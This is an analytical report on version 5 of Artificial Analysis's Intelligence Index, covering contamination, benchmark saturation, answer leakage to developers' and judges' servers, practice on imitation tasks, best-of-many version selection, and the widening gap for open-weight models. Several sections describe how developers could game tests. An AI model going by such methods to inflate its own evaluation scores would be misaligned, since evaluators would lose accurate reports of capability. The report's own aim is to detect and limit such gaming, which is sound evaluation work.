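None of these studies measured the four public tests in version 5, so any estimate for the index is rough. Having seen the questions seems to raise scores by up to 8 points on easy arithmetic and by about 6 to 11 points on a full set of well-known coding tasks. The four public tests make up 40% of the index, so if all of them were as inflated as SWE-bench Verified, index scores would be 2.4 to 4.5 points too high. Inflation on SWE-bench Verified differed by about 5 points between DeepSeek-v4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, which would be 2 points on the index. That could change the order of models with similar scores, but it would not lift a weak model's score to that of a strong one.

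The true figure is probably lower for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, because their tasks are newer than SWE-bench's and have had less time to spread. HLE-Diamond is more exposed because its questions are older and its short answers are easy to memorise. But a model that would solve 68% of it unaided would gain only 3 points on the test from memorising a tenth of the answers, or 0.3 points on the index after weighting.

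Practice has produced much larger differences, of 19 and 27 points, but mostly between models that had practised a task and models that had little exposure to it. Leading developers in 2026 presumably all train their models for coding and office work, so the differences among those models are likely to be smaller, though how much smaller is the largest uncertainty here.

Developers differ, but not consistently by country. The model families with the most persistent drops on GSM1k came from an American company and a French one. On SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese model lost the fewest points, and once its higher score is taken into account, it seems to have relied on memory about as much as GPT-5.4-mini. Only the AIME scores suggest that Chinese developers gain more from old questions. Those scores make some extra inflation on public mathematics tests plausible, but they cover only nineteen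 models and two 30-question exams, which is too little evidence to conclude the same about coding or office work.

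## Whether private questions stop developers from training to the test

Hiding questions makes scores more accurate only if developers can't get the same advantage another way. One study suggests they can, because it found that benchmarks with private test data become saturated just as public ones do.

### A comparison of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) examines why some benchmarks stop separating the best models sooner than others. The team started with 190 benchmarks cited in 61 model reports from developers and kept text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. It then added some that researchers often cite and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 56 were public and 4 were private.

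For each benchmark, the team calculated a saturation index from the five best scores. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best and *n* the number of questions, then

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

SE estimates how much the gap between first and fifth place could vary by chance. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and close to 0 when it is large. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. SE was 3.4 points, so *S* = exp(−(1.0 / 3.4)²) = 0.92, which the team classed as very high. On Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Diamond, the gap was 11.4 points and *S* was 0.22.

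Nearly half of the benchmarks (29 of 60) had high or very high saturation, meaning an *S* of at least 0.7. The team then fitted a regression to estimate how each property of a benchmark relates to *S* when the other properties stay the same. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and benchmarks with more questions were less so. Whether the test data were public or private made no reliable difference. Age was not masking a difference, since the public and private benchmarks were similarly old.

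Akhtar and Reuel put this more strongly in the slides for their conference talk, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They list private test sets under myths and write that these have "no protective effect" once the kind of questions a test contains becomes known. The condition about what is known is their interpretation, because they recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin, but not what developers knew about it.

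Florian Brand reanalysed the data and found mislabelled entries, but got the same result. Labelling errors are therefore an unlikely explanation for it.

### How much the comparison can show

The study included only four private benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy. If secrecy halved the chance that a benchmark is saturated, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would look no better than the public one. The study is still fairly good evidence that secrecy does not prevent saturation indefinitely.

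The categories also depend on a debatable choice. The team used √*n* where a standard formula would use *n*, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats a test of 500 questions as though it had about 22. With the standard formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The finding about size also results partly from how the index is calculated. If Math-500 had 50,000 questions and the same five scores, its *S* would fall from 0.92 to 0.42.

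A more basic problem is that *S* measures how close together the top models' scores are, and gaming can push those scores together or apart. Suppose the best five models score between 58% and 60% on a test of 1,000 questions, which gives an *S* of 0.97. If the leading developer then trains on leaked answers and its score rises to 72%, *S* drops to 0.25, and the cheating makes the benchmark look better by this measure.

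Real progress saturates tests too. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself and say it may simply mean that models have mastered a task. Suppose the best models score 30% on a private test and improve by 20 points a year because they are getting better at the task. They will reach 90% in three years. On an equally hard public test, where access to the questions adds 8 points, they will reach 90% in about 2.6 years. The public scores would be inflated throughout, yet the two tests would saturate less than five months apart. That difference would be almost impossible to see in the study, whose benchmarks ranged from 1 to 114 months old.

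The case for private tests in the Intelligence Index is about the accuracy of scores, so the study doesn't refute it. But the study does raise a design problem for version 5, because large tests separate models better, while private tests written by experts tend to be small because the questions are expensive. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, AA-Briefcase has 91, and the scored part of CritPt has 40.

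### What reaches the developers' servers

To test a proprietary model, Artificial Analysis must send the questions to servers that the developer or a partner controls. One complete run of the five private tests involves about 4,500 attempts. AA-Briefcase's software environment is offline, but the model runs outside it, so every file the model opens must be sent to the model.

These requests sometimes also contain reference versions of earlier work, which Artificial Analysis supplies because the model starts each AA-Briefcase task afresh. Someone who read the full record of a test could therefore find something close to an answer key for some of the earlier tasks.

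The judges receive even more sensitive material, because they need to know what counts as a correct answer. AI models mark three of the five private tests, wholly or in part. OpenAI's models receive the answers to AA-Omniscience and the grading criteria for FrontierCode. For AA-Briefcase, the judge sees the task, one requirement and the submitted work. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share this job, and each requirement always goes to the same judge, so each company's model repeatedly receives the same set of requirements, roughly a third of the total.

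The three tests make up 45% of the index. Their grading material goes to the judges even when the model being tested is open-weight and Artificial Analysis could run it without involving the developer. OpenAI obtained most of FrontierMath's solutions by paying for the benchmark, whereas here a company's systems receive answers because Artificial Analysis is its customer.

None of this shows that a developer has looked. A company would have to search its customers' data, use what it found and keep its staff quiet about it. It would risk its relations with every business customer to gain a few points on an index. The judges may also run on a cloud company's servers, where the model's developer might have no access to the requests.

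But anyone with access who wanted to find the material could easily do so by searching the requests for a sentence from the published AA-Briefcase prompts. Undisclosed accounts therefore give only limited protection. They hide who the customer is, but the text of the requests would still identify the test.

Artificial Analysis could reduce the exposure by using open-weight judges on hardware it controls, at least for AA-Omniscience, where marking mostly means comparing short answers. It could also check for leaks by using only a randomly chosen half of a new question set for six months and holding back the rest. If models released afterwards scored higher on the used half, that would suggest that questions or answers had leaked. Comparing the old and new questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 would be a poorer test, because the company dropped old questions that had become too easy and kept harder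 ones.

### Practising on imitations

Developers can still train on imitations of a private test. The forum post *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes a best case, in which companies concentrate on the topics that popular benchmarks cover, and a worst case, in which they repeatedly adjust their training against a benchmark itself. Keeping the questions private makes the worst case harder, but companies can still concentrate on the topics a benchmark covers.

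Version 5 gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each, so a company that wanted to climb the ranking would know roughly where to focus its effort.

AutomationBench is probably the easiest of the private tests to imitate. Its public GitHub repository comes with simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and software marks the results by checking the final state of those apps. A developer could write new tasks in the same format and train a model on them, with a program rewarding each success, which is a standard way to train agents. Even if the 657 private tasks stayed secret, the model would already have practised on thousands like them. However, AutomationBench makes up only 5% of the index.

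*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) suggests how much such practice can matter. It examined Chatbot Arena, an older ranking from the organisation behind Agent Arena, where visitors type in whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. No developer can know a visitor's question in advance, so in this respect the test is even more secure than a private set. But some developers had far more access than others to data from earlier conversations. The paper estimated that even limited extra Arena data could improve a model's result by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same kind of conversations. An improvement of that size would take a model from 20% to about 42%.

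This is the top of the estimated range, and part of the gain may be a real improvement at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. Artificial Analysis also releases far less material than thousands of user conversations. Still, the result suggests that keeping questions private is not enough to prevent developers from preparing for them.

### Publishing the best of many versions

The same paper found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before releasing one, and could withdraw scores they didn't want. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Even if a company never sees the questions, picking the best of many results lets luck inflate the score, as it does when developers tune a model to a public test.

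If ten equally good versions have scores that vary around their true level with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will be 1.54σ above that level on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 2σ above.

For the Intelligence Index, σ is probably between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The lower figure comes from Artificial Analysis's estimate that repeated runs of the same model on version 4.0 of the index stayed within 1 point 95% of the time. But two equally good versions of a model may also differ in which questions they can answer. If each model version had an independent 50% chance of passing each question, σ would be about 1.5 points for version 5 of the index, even without counting AA-Briefcase. The real figure should be lower, since versions of one model tend to get the same questions right.

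| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | In index points if σ = 0.5 | In index points if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 1.0 | 3.0 |

An advantage of 1 or 2 points could have decided first place at the end of October, when one point separated Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5, but it could not turn a mediocre model into a leading one.

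The table also overstates the problem when versions differ in quality, because the best score then partly reflects a better version. Suppose the true levels of ten versions have a standard deviation of 1 point and σ is 0.5. The best score will be about 1.7 points above the average of the ten, and only a fifth of that, or 0.3 points, will be luck.

The Arena disputed the paper's findings. It said that any developer could submit models, and that a developer who submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but not the one about inflated scores. If every company tested ten versions and published the best one, they would all have the same opportunity, but the published scores would still tend to be too high. The Arena also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. That is reasonable, but it could publish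 the number of versions a company had tested without giving their scores.

Chatbot Arena has one protection that version 5 lacks. People keep voting on new questions after a model's release, so a lucky early score should gradually fall towards the model's true level. A private test uses the same questions for months. Repeating it removes some of the luck, and Artificial Analysis runs CritPt five times and FrontierCode three times for each model, but it runs AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA only once. Repeating a test also can't show whether a version of a model happens to suit its particular questions.

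CritPt carries an additional risk because labs can apply to use its grading server. A lab with access could submit answers from many versions of a model and learn how each scored, without seeing a solution or involving Artificial Analysis. It would not know for certain which 40 problems count towards the index, but improving on all 70 would probably help the model's index score just as much.

### Which safeguards are in use

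A tester can limit all of these methods to some extent. The table lists the main safeguards and what Artificial Analysis has said about using them.

| Safeguard | What it does | Artificial Analysis's use |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed test accounts | Make it harder to recognise a test or supply a special model | Yes, to repeat its tests |
| Data-retention terms | Require the developer to delete the questions or not to train on them | Its descriptions of the nine tests mention none |
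| Limits on submissions | Reduce the gain from testing many versions | Its descriptions of the nine tests mention none |
| Replacing questions | Makes leaked questions and narrow practice less useful | Yes, but at irregular intervals |

The undisclosed accounts can show whether customers get the model that the company tested, but only after the model's release, when the press has already reported its launch-day score.

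A tester could deal with leaks most directly by insisting that a developer delete each request after answering it, or at least promise not to train on it. Outsiders could then point to that promise, though they would struggle to check whether the developer had kept it. Artificial Analysis may well have such terms with some companies, since business contracts often cover the use of data. If so, it could publish them with little downside.

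Artificial Analysis could easily limit submissions by testing only one version of each model before release, or it could publish the number of versions it had tested. Readers can already see when a company's best score comes from its most expensive setting, but they can't see whether a model was the only version tested or the one that happened to score highest out of ten.

Replacing questions protects against leaks, imitation and lucky selection, which makes it the most useful of the four. Artificial Analysis did this on a large scale in AA-Omniscience v1.1, and Cognition did it in FrontierCode 2.0. AA-Briefcase's update from version 1 to 1.1 changed only how Artificial Analysis calculates ratings. Every developer whose model has been tested on AA-Briefcase since it joined the index in September has received the same 91 tasks.

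Public tests can use this safeguard too. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks and repaired 19 for version 4.0, and they now treat the benchmark as under continuous revision. A public test that changes every few months may protect better against training to the test than a private one that stays the same for two years.

Replacing questions does not always prevent saturation. LiveBench regularly adds new questions to reduce contamination, but it had a saturation index of 0.99 in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, even though the best models scored only about 79%. New questions of the same kind will not separate models that are about equally good at answering them. They can also take a long time to write. At more than 40 hours a task, rewriting all 132 tasks in FrontierCode would take over 5,000 hours.

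### The top score since October

The top score on version 5 rose 7 points in about a month, from 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 at launch to 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The rise is too large for luck alone, since picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 3 points even with the higher estimate of σ. Anthropic also probably did not achieve it mainly by preparing for the newest tests, because much of the training for a model released in November must have happened before version 5 existed. However, all the private tests except FrontierCode had been in the index since September or earlier, so developers had time to study their published descriptions.

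Most of the 7-point increase probably reflects a better model. Fable and Opus are separate lines of Anthropic models, so the increase does not measure how much one model improved. It also does not show whether the private tests are working, since real improvement and successful training to the test would both raise the total. The results on individual tests are more informative. To gain all 7 points from the public tests, Fable 5.2 would have needed to beat Opus 5.5 by an average of 17.5 points on them, compared with about 12 points if the whole gain had come from the private tests. A rise confined to the public tests would suggest training to the test, though it could also mean that the new model was especially good at science or work in a terminal, which those tests emphasise.

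Earlier versions of the index do not give a normal rate of progress to compare against, because Artificial Analysis kept changing the tests. Changes in grading can also move scores. The company reported that better grading alone raised scores slightly in version 4.1.1, and it regraded every model's CritPt answers in November. Grading changes could therefore account for a small part of the rise from 58 to 65.

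## What the wider gap for open-weight models shows

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3 of the index and 46 on version 5, going from 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 to 12 points behind. The whole difference came from the tests, because the model had not changed.

Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights when version 5 came out. The best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32. That was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36, as Artificial Analysis pointed out. On version 4.3, the best downloadable model was 12 points behind the leader, according to a calculation by The Decoder that Pearl quoted. The gap widened by 9 points if Kimi counts as open, and by 14 if it doesn't.

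The table compares version 5 with the version 4.3 scores that Willison (2026) gave in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | v4.3 | v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

Opus scored the same on version 5 as before and Astra scored higher, so the new version is not simply harder. Argon, a proprietary model, also lost ground, going from 5 points behind Opus to 8 behind. Kimi's fall to ninth place exaggerates its decline, because it was only 4 points behind sixth-place Argon.

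### Where the 12 points come from

Each test contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. HLE-Diamond, for example, contributes 0.10 × (68 − 37) = 3.1 points to Opus's lead over Kimi.

| Evaluation | Private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.10 |
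| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.08 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.60 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 5% | 70% | 73% | −0.15 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 5% | 26% | 31% | −0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 10% | 67% or less | 67% | 0 or less |
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | 15% | 1,812 Elo or less | 1,672 Elo | 1.05 or less |
| AA-Omniscience | Yes | 15% | | | The rest |
| Total | | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

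The AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf scores come from Franzen's (2026) VentureBeat article *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It was published just before version 5, which kept both tests. Kimi's 25.5% on FrontierCode comes from 杨.

The last three tests must add about 0.9 points together to bring the total to 12. Opus can't have gained on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi scored highest of any model. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rates Kimi at 1,672, give or take 10. The highest rating at the launch of version 5 was 1,812, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Opus's lead there is worth at most 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 points. AA-Omniscience accounts for the small remainder.

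More than half of the gap (6.85 of 12 points) comes from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. The index scores are rounded, so the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 13 points, but these two tests would still account for more than half of it.

Kimi trails Opus by less on the private tests than on the public ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Kimi owed its old score to familiarity with public questions. The four public tests have 40% of the weight and contribute about 6.5 points to the gap, so Kimi trails by an average of roughly 16 points on them. The five private tests have 60% of the weight and contribute about 5.5 points, so Kimi trails by an average of about 9 points on them.

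Kimi's results on individual private tests are also hard to explain if it only does well on questions it has seen. It beats Opus on AutomationBench-AA. On AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, it is level with Claude Fable 5.1 (1,669) and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 (1,653). Sonnet 5.5 was rated 140 points higher than Kimi, which means it would beat Kimi about 69% of the time.

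FrontierCode is the only private test where Kimi scores badly enough to affect the total much. But two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna, scored 25.7% and 25.2%, almost the same as Kimi. The test mainly separates the best Anthropic and OpenAI models from the rest.

### From 3 points to 12

In version 4.3, Opus led Kimi by 61% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and by 32% to 25% on the original CritPt, but trailed on GDP.pdf, which then had twice its present weight. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional tasks that version 5 dropped, Opus had a rating of 1,866 and Kimi 1,846. If Artificial Analysis converted those ratings the way it converts AA-Briefcase's, the difference added 0.1 points to the gap between the models' index scores.

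| What changed | Gap in v4.3 | Gap in v5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science added | | 3.75 | +3.75 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 added | | 3.08 | +3.08 |
| HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam | 0.90 | 3.10 | +2.20 |
| CritPt revised and shortened | 0.70 | 1.60 | +0.90 |
| GDP.pdf's weight halved | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| GDPval-AA removed | 0.10 | | −0.10 |
| AutomationBench-AA kept | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
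| All other tests, and rounding | 1.95 | 0.87 | −1.08 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | +9 |

The last effect is negative probably because version 5 removed SciCode and AA-LCR, and Opus had been ahead on at least one of them. Rounding alone could also explain it, since it can shift the total change by up to 2 points.

FrontierCode is the only private test that version 5 added. Even if Kimi trailed on it entirely because Moonshot could not see the tasks, the added secrecy would explain only 3.1 of the 9 extra points.

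The real figure is probably below 1. In the experiment with disguised code, different models' losses differed by about 5 points. On a test with FrontierCode's weight, that advantage would be worth 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 index points. A developer could have gained more by practising on similar tasks, but keeping the test secret would not have removed that advantage.

### How removing easy questions widens a gap

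The gap grew partly because CritPt now has fewer questions. If two models both solve all 30 of the easy questions that Artificial Analysis removed, their difference in correct answers stays the same but is divided by 40 instead of 70, so the gap in percentage points grows by a factor of 70/40 = 1.75.

On the 40 remaining questions, Opus averaged 24.4 correct answers and Kimi averaged 18. If both also solved the other 30, they would score 77.7% and 68.6% on the full set, a gap of 9 points instead of 16. CritPt would then contribute 0.9 points to the index gap instead of 1.6.

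Kimi may not have solved all 30 removed questions, since it may not have been one of the seven models whose results determined which ones to remove. If it failed about five of them, its deficit on the full set would also have been 16 points, so the removal would have made no difference. If it failed more, the removal helped it.

A test of 40 questions is also very imprecise. If the questions are a random sample of all the problems that physicists might have set, the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 40) = 7.7 points for Opus's score and 7.9 points for Kimi's. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the scores is about 22 points, which is larger than the difference itself. This margin is an upper limit, because both models answered the same questions and five attempts at each question remove some of the luck. If the two models' results are correlated at 0.5, the margin is about 15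 points, so CritPt's contribution could be anything from almost nothing to 3 index points.

The other contributions are less doubtful. By the same cautious method, the margin of error is 16 points for Terminal-Bench-Science's 70 tasks, 11 for FrontierCode's 132 and 4 for HLE-Diamond's 1,000. Kimi trails by clearly more than the margin on each test. For the four tests together, the margin is about 3.7 index points, so a new set of questions of the same kinds might have produced a gap of 8 or 15 index points, but a gap of 3 is very unlikely.

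Removing questions may explain even more of the wider gap on HLE-Diamond than on CritPt. When HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam, Opus's score rose from 61% to 68% and Kimi's fell from 52% to 37%. Kimi's fall is weak evidence that it had memorised answers, because both exams are public and memorised answers should still help on any question that the new exam kept.

If Artificial Analysis had used all 2,500 questions on the old exam, Opus's 9-point lead over Kimi would have meant 225 more correct answers. If HLE-Diamond is a subset of those questions, and the two models did equally well on the 1,500 left out, the whole difference of 225 would come from the 1,000 that remain, and the lead would grow to 22.5 points. Models do tend to score alike on the questions a careful editor would remove, such as easy ones, which nearly all models get right, and ones with a faulty answer key, which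 nearly all get "wrong".

That leaves 8.5 of the 31 points to explain. On the same assumptions, Kimi would have scored 62% on the omitted questions and Opus 56%, a difference slightly too large to put down to chance. Repaired wording or a different test setup could explain it. So could contamination, because a model trained on a faulty answer key can score on a bad question by repeating the wrong answer. Since both exams are public and Kimi's weights are now available, anyone could check for contamination by comparing how often Kimi and other models give answers that reviewers of the exam have found to be wrong.

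### Science, or tests that are new

Hsu's explanation, that Chinese labs had neglected mathematics and science, fits where Kimi loses points. Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt have a quarter of the weight but contribute 5.35 points, or 45% of the gap.

It explains less well why the gap grew, because version 5 does not contain much more science. Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and SciCode made up 30% of the weight in version 4.3, and HLE-Diamond, CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science make up 35% in version 5. The kind of science did change. SciCode tests models on writing scientific programs, which a strong programmer can often do, whereas in Terminal-Bench-Science a model has to carry out a research workflow and gets credit only if the work passes every check.

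Version 5 gave weight to a weakness that Moonshot had already disclosed when it announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's launch table, which Franzen reproduced, put the model at 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63.3% for Opus and 68.1% for Astra. Artificial Analysis also measured a 25-point gap between the model and Opus.

Other open-weight models do much worse on this test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open-weight models Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10%. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 0.15 × (59 − 13) = 6.9 points of DeepSeek's 26-point gap with Opus, and FrontierCode accounts for 2.7.

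A public test can also expose weak preparation if it is new, as in the main Terminal-Bench series. Mozilla reported scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public Terminal-Bench 2.1, but cautioned that developers had run most such comparisons themselves. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public, Artificial Analysis reported 13% for K3 and 39.9% for Sol, so the gap grew from half a point to about 27 points.

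Saturation explains some of that, since two models near the top of an easy test can't have very different scores. But the pattern also fits the suspicion that K3's developers had prepared closely for the older tasks, or at least for tasks of that difficulty.

Moonshot then closed the gap within months. K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 54 points more than K3. It gained only 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 2 each on CritPt and SciCode. Franzen took this as a sign of better task execution more than better general reasoning.

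The wider gap might also be a sign of practice aimed at a well-known benchmark. K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same kind of environment, and by 20 on FrontierCode, which also involves programming. Practice would produce this pattern, but so would a model being good with a terminal and weak at science and code style. The next few releases may help distinguish these explanations. If open-weight models catch up on Terminal-Bench-Science as quickly as Kimi did on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but stay behind on FrontierCode, access to the tasks will look more important than it does now.

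### What each model spends

Version 5 also rewards models that work longer on each task. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 10 to 20. This would widen the gap for any model that works less on each task than the leader does.

Opus scored 58 at a cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at $0.98. Kimi scored 46 at $3.68, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. If Opus's score rises steadily with the logarithm of its cost, it would score about 48 at Kimi's cost, and the gap would be 2 points rather than 12. This is a rough estimate from two Opus settings, and prices also reflect each company's profit margin.

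OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, 9 points more than Kimi for about a third of the cost. So differences in spending could explain much of the gap between Kimi and Opus, but not the gap between Kimi and the leading proprietary models as a whole.

### The gap measured in days

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis released the Progress Index, which compares models across time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the method that CAISI adapted to evaluate DeepSeek. 杨 reported that the index covers the main language models released since November 2022 and that its design draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI.

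To handle whole benchmarks instead of single questions, a common version of the method adds a slope to the formula given earlier. The expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

where *θ* and *δ* again stand for ability and difficulty, and the slope *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard, because, as Epoch AI explains, the difficulty follows from the results of models that took several of them.

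This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 73%. With a slope of 1, B's ability is 1 unit higher. If B scores 50% on a newer, harder benchmark where model C scores 73%, C is 1 unit above B and therefore 2 above A. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

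Replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one affects such an index much less than it affects a weighted average, because the method adjusts for difficulty. It doesn't adjust for contamination, so if preparation raised a model's scores on several public tests, the gain would count as ability. The Progress Index can therefore be used to check how much the change of tests distorted the gap, but not whether anyone had gamed the tests.

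Raschka calculated the lags in days from the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. While commentators were discussing how far Kimi had fallen, its lag at release was shorter than that of any other model Raschka lists: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

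The gap grew to 93 days by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. It was 52 days if measured from Fable 5.1 to 23 October, when customers could first use Kimi through Moonshot's own service. That date is fairer for comparing what the labs can do, while the later date when the weights were released is better for people who need to run the model themselves. Neither comparison includes models that labs had finished but not released, as Raschka acknowledges.

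A lag measured in days can understate the gap in scores when the leading models start improving faster. The top proprietary score was about 323 in June (Claude Fable 5), about 337 on 1 September (Fable 5.1) and 368 in November (Fable 5.2). It rose about 14 points in the 12 weeks before September and 31 in the three months after. At the earlier pace, open-weight models would need about six months to get from Kimi's level to Fable 5.2's.

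New releases can also widen the gap. On the main index, Kimi still scored 46 in November, when the top score reached 65. The gap grew from 12 points to 19 in about a month on the same nine tests, almost as much as it had grown when the tests changed.

Epoch AI's index shows a similar lag to the Progress Index. Mozilla, citing Epoch's data, put the gap between the best open and closed models at 5 points on 1 September, compared with an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, 5 points would be about two and a half months. The best open-weight models then were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and Raschka's figure for K3 at its release, 95 days, is fairly close. But the two indexes use similar methods and share some tests, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

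Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's fit to METR's data gave 4.4 months, and in the spring CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and dates. But CAISI used a method similar to the Progress Index's and gave hard and held-out tests much of the weight, so the choice of tests evidently still matters after a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

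Cloutier and colleagues object to measuring all models on one scale, so they divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and used a separate set of benchmarks for each. They ran most of the tests themselves. In their account, a leading lab pulls ahead at the start of an era, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. They found that in each era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

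Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and where each one starts is partly a matter of judgement. Still, a cycle like this would produce what happened in October. When an index adds tests of the newest abilities, open-weight models will fall behind on it, even if they are catching up on everything the old tests measured.
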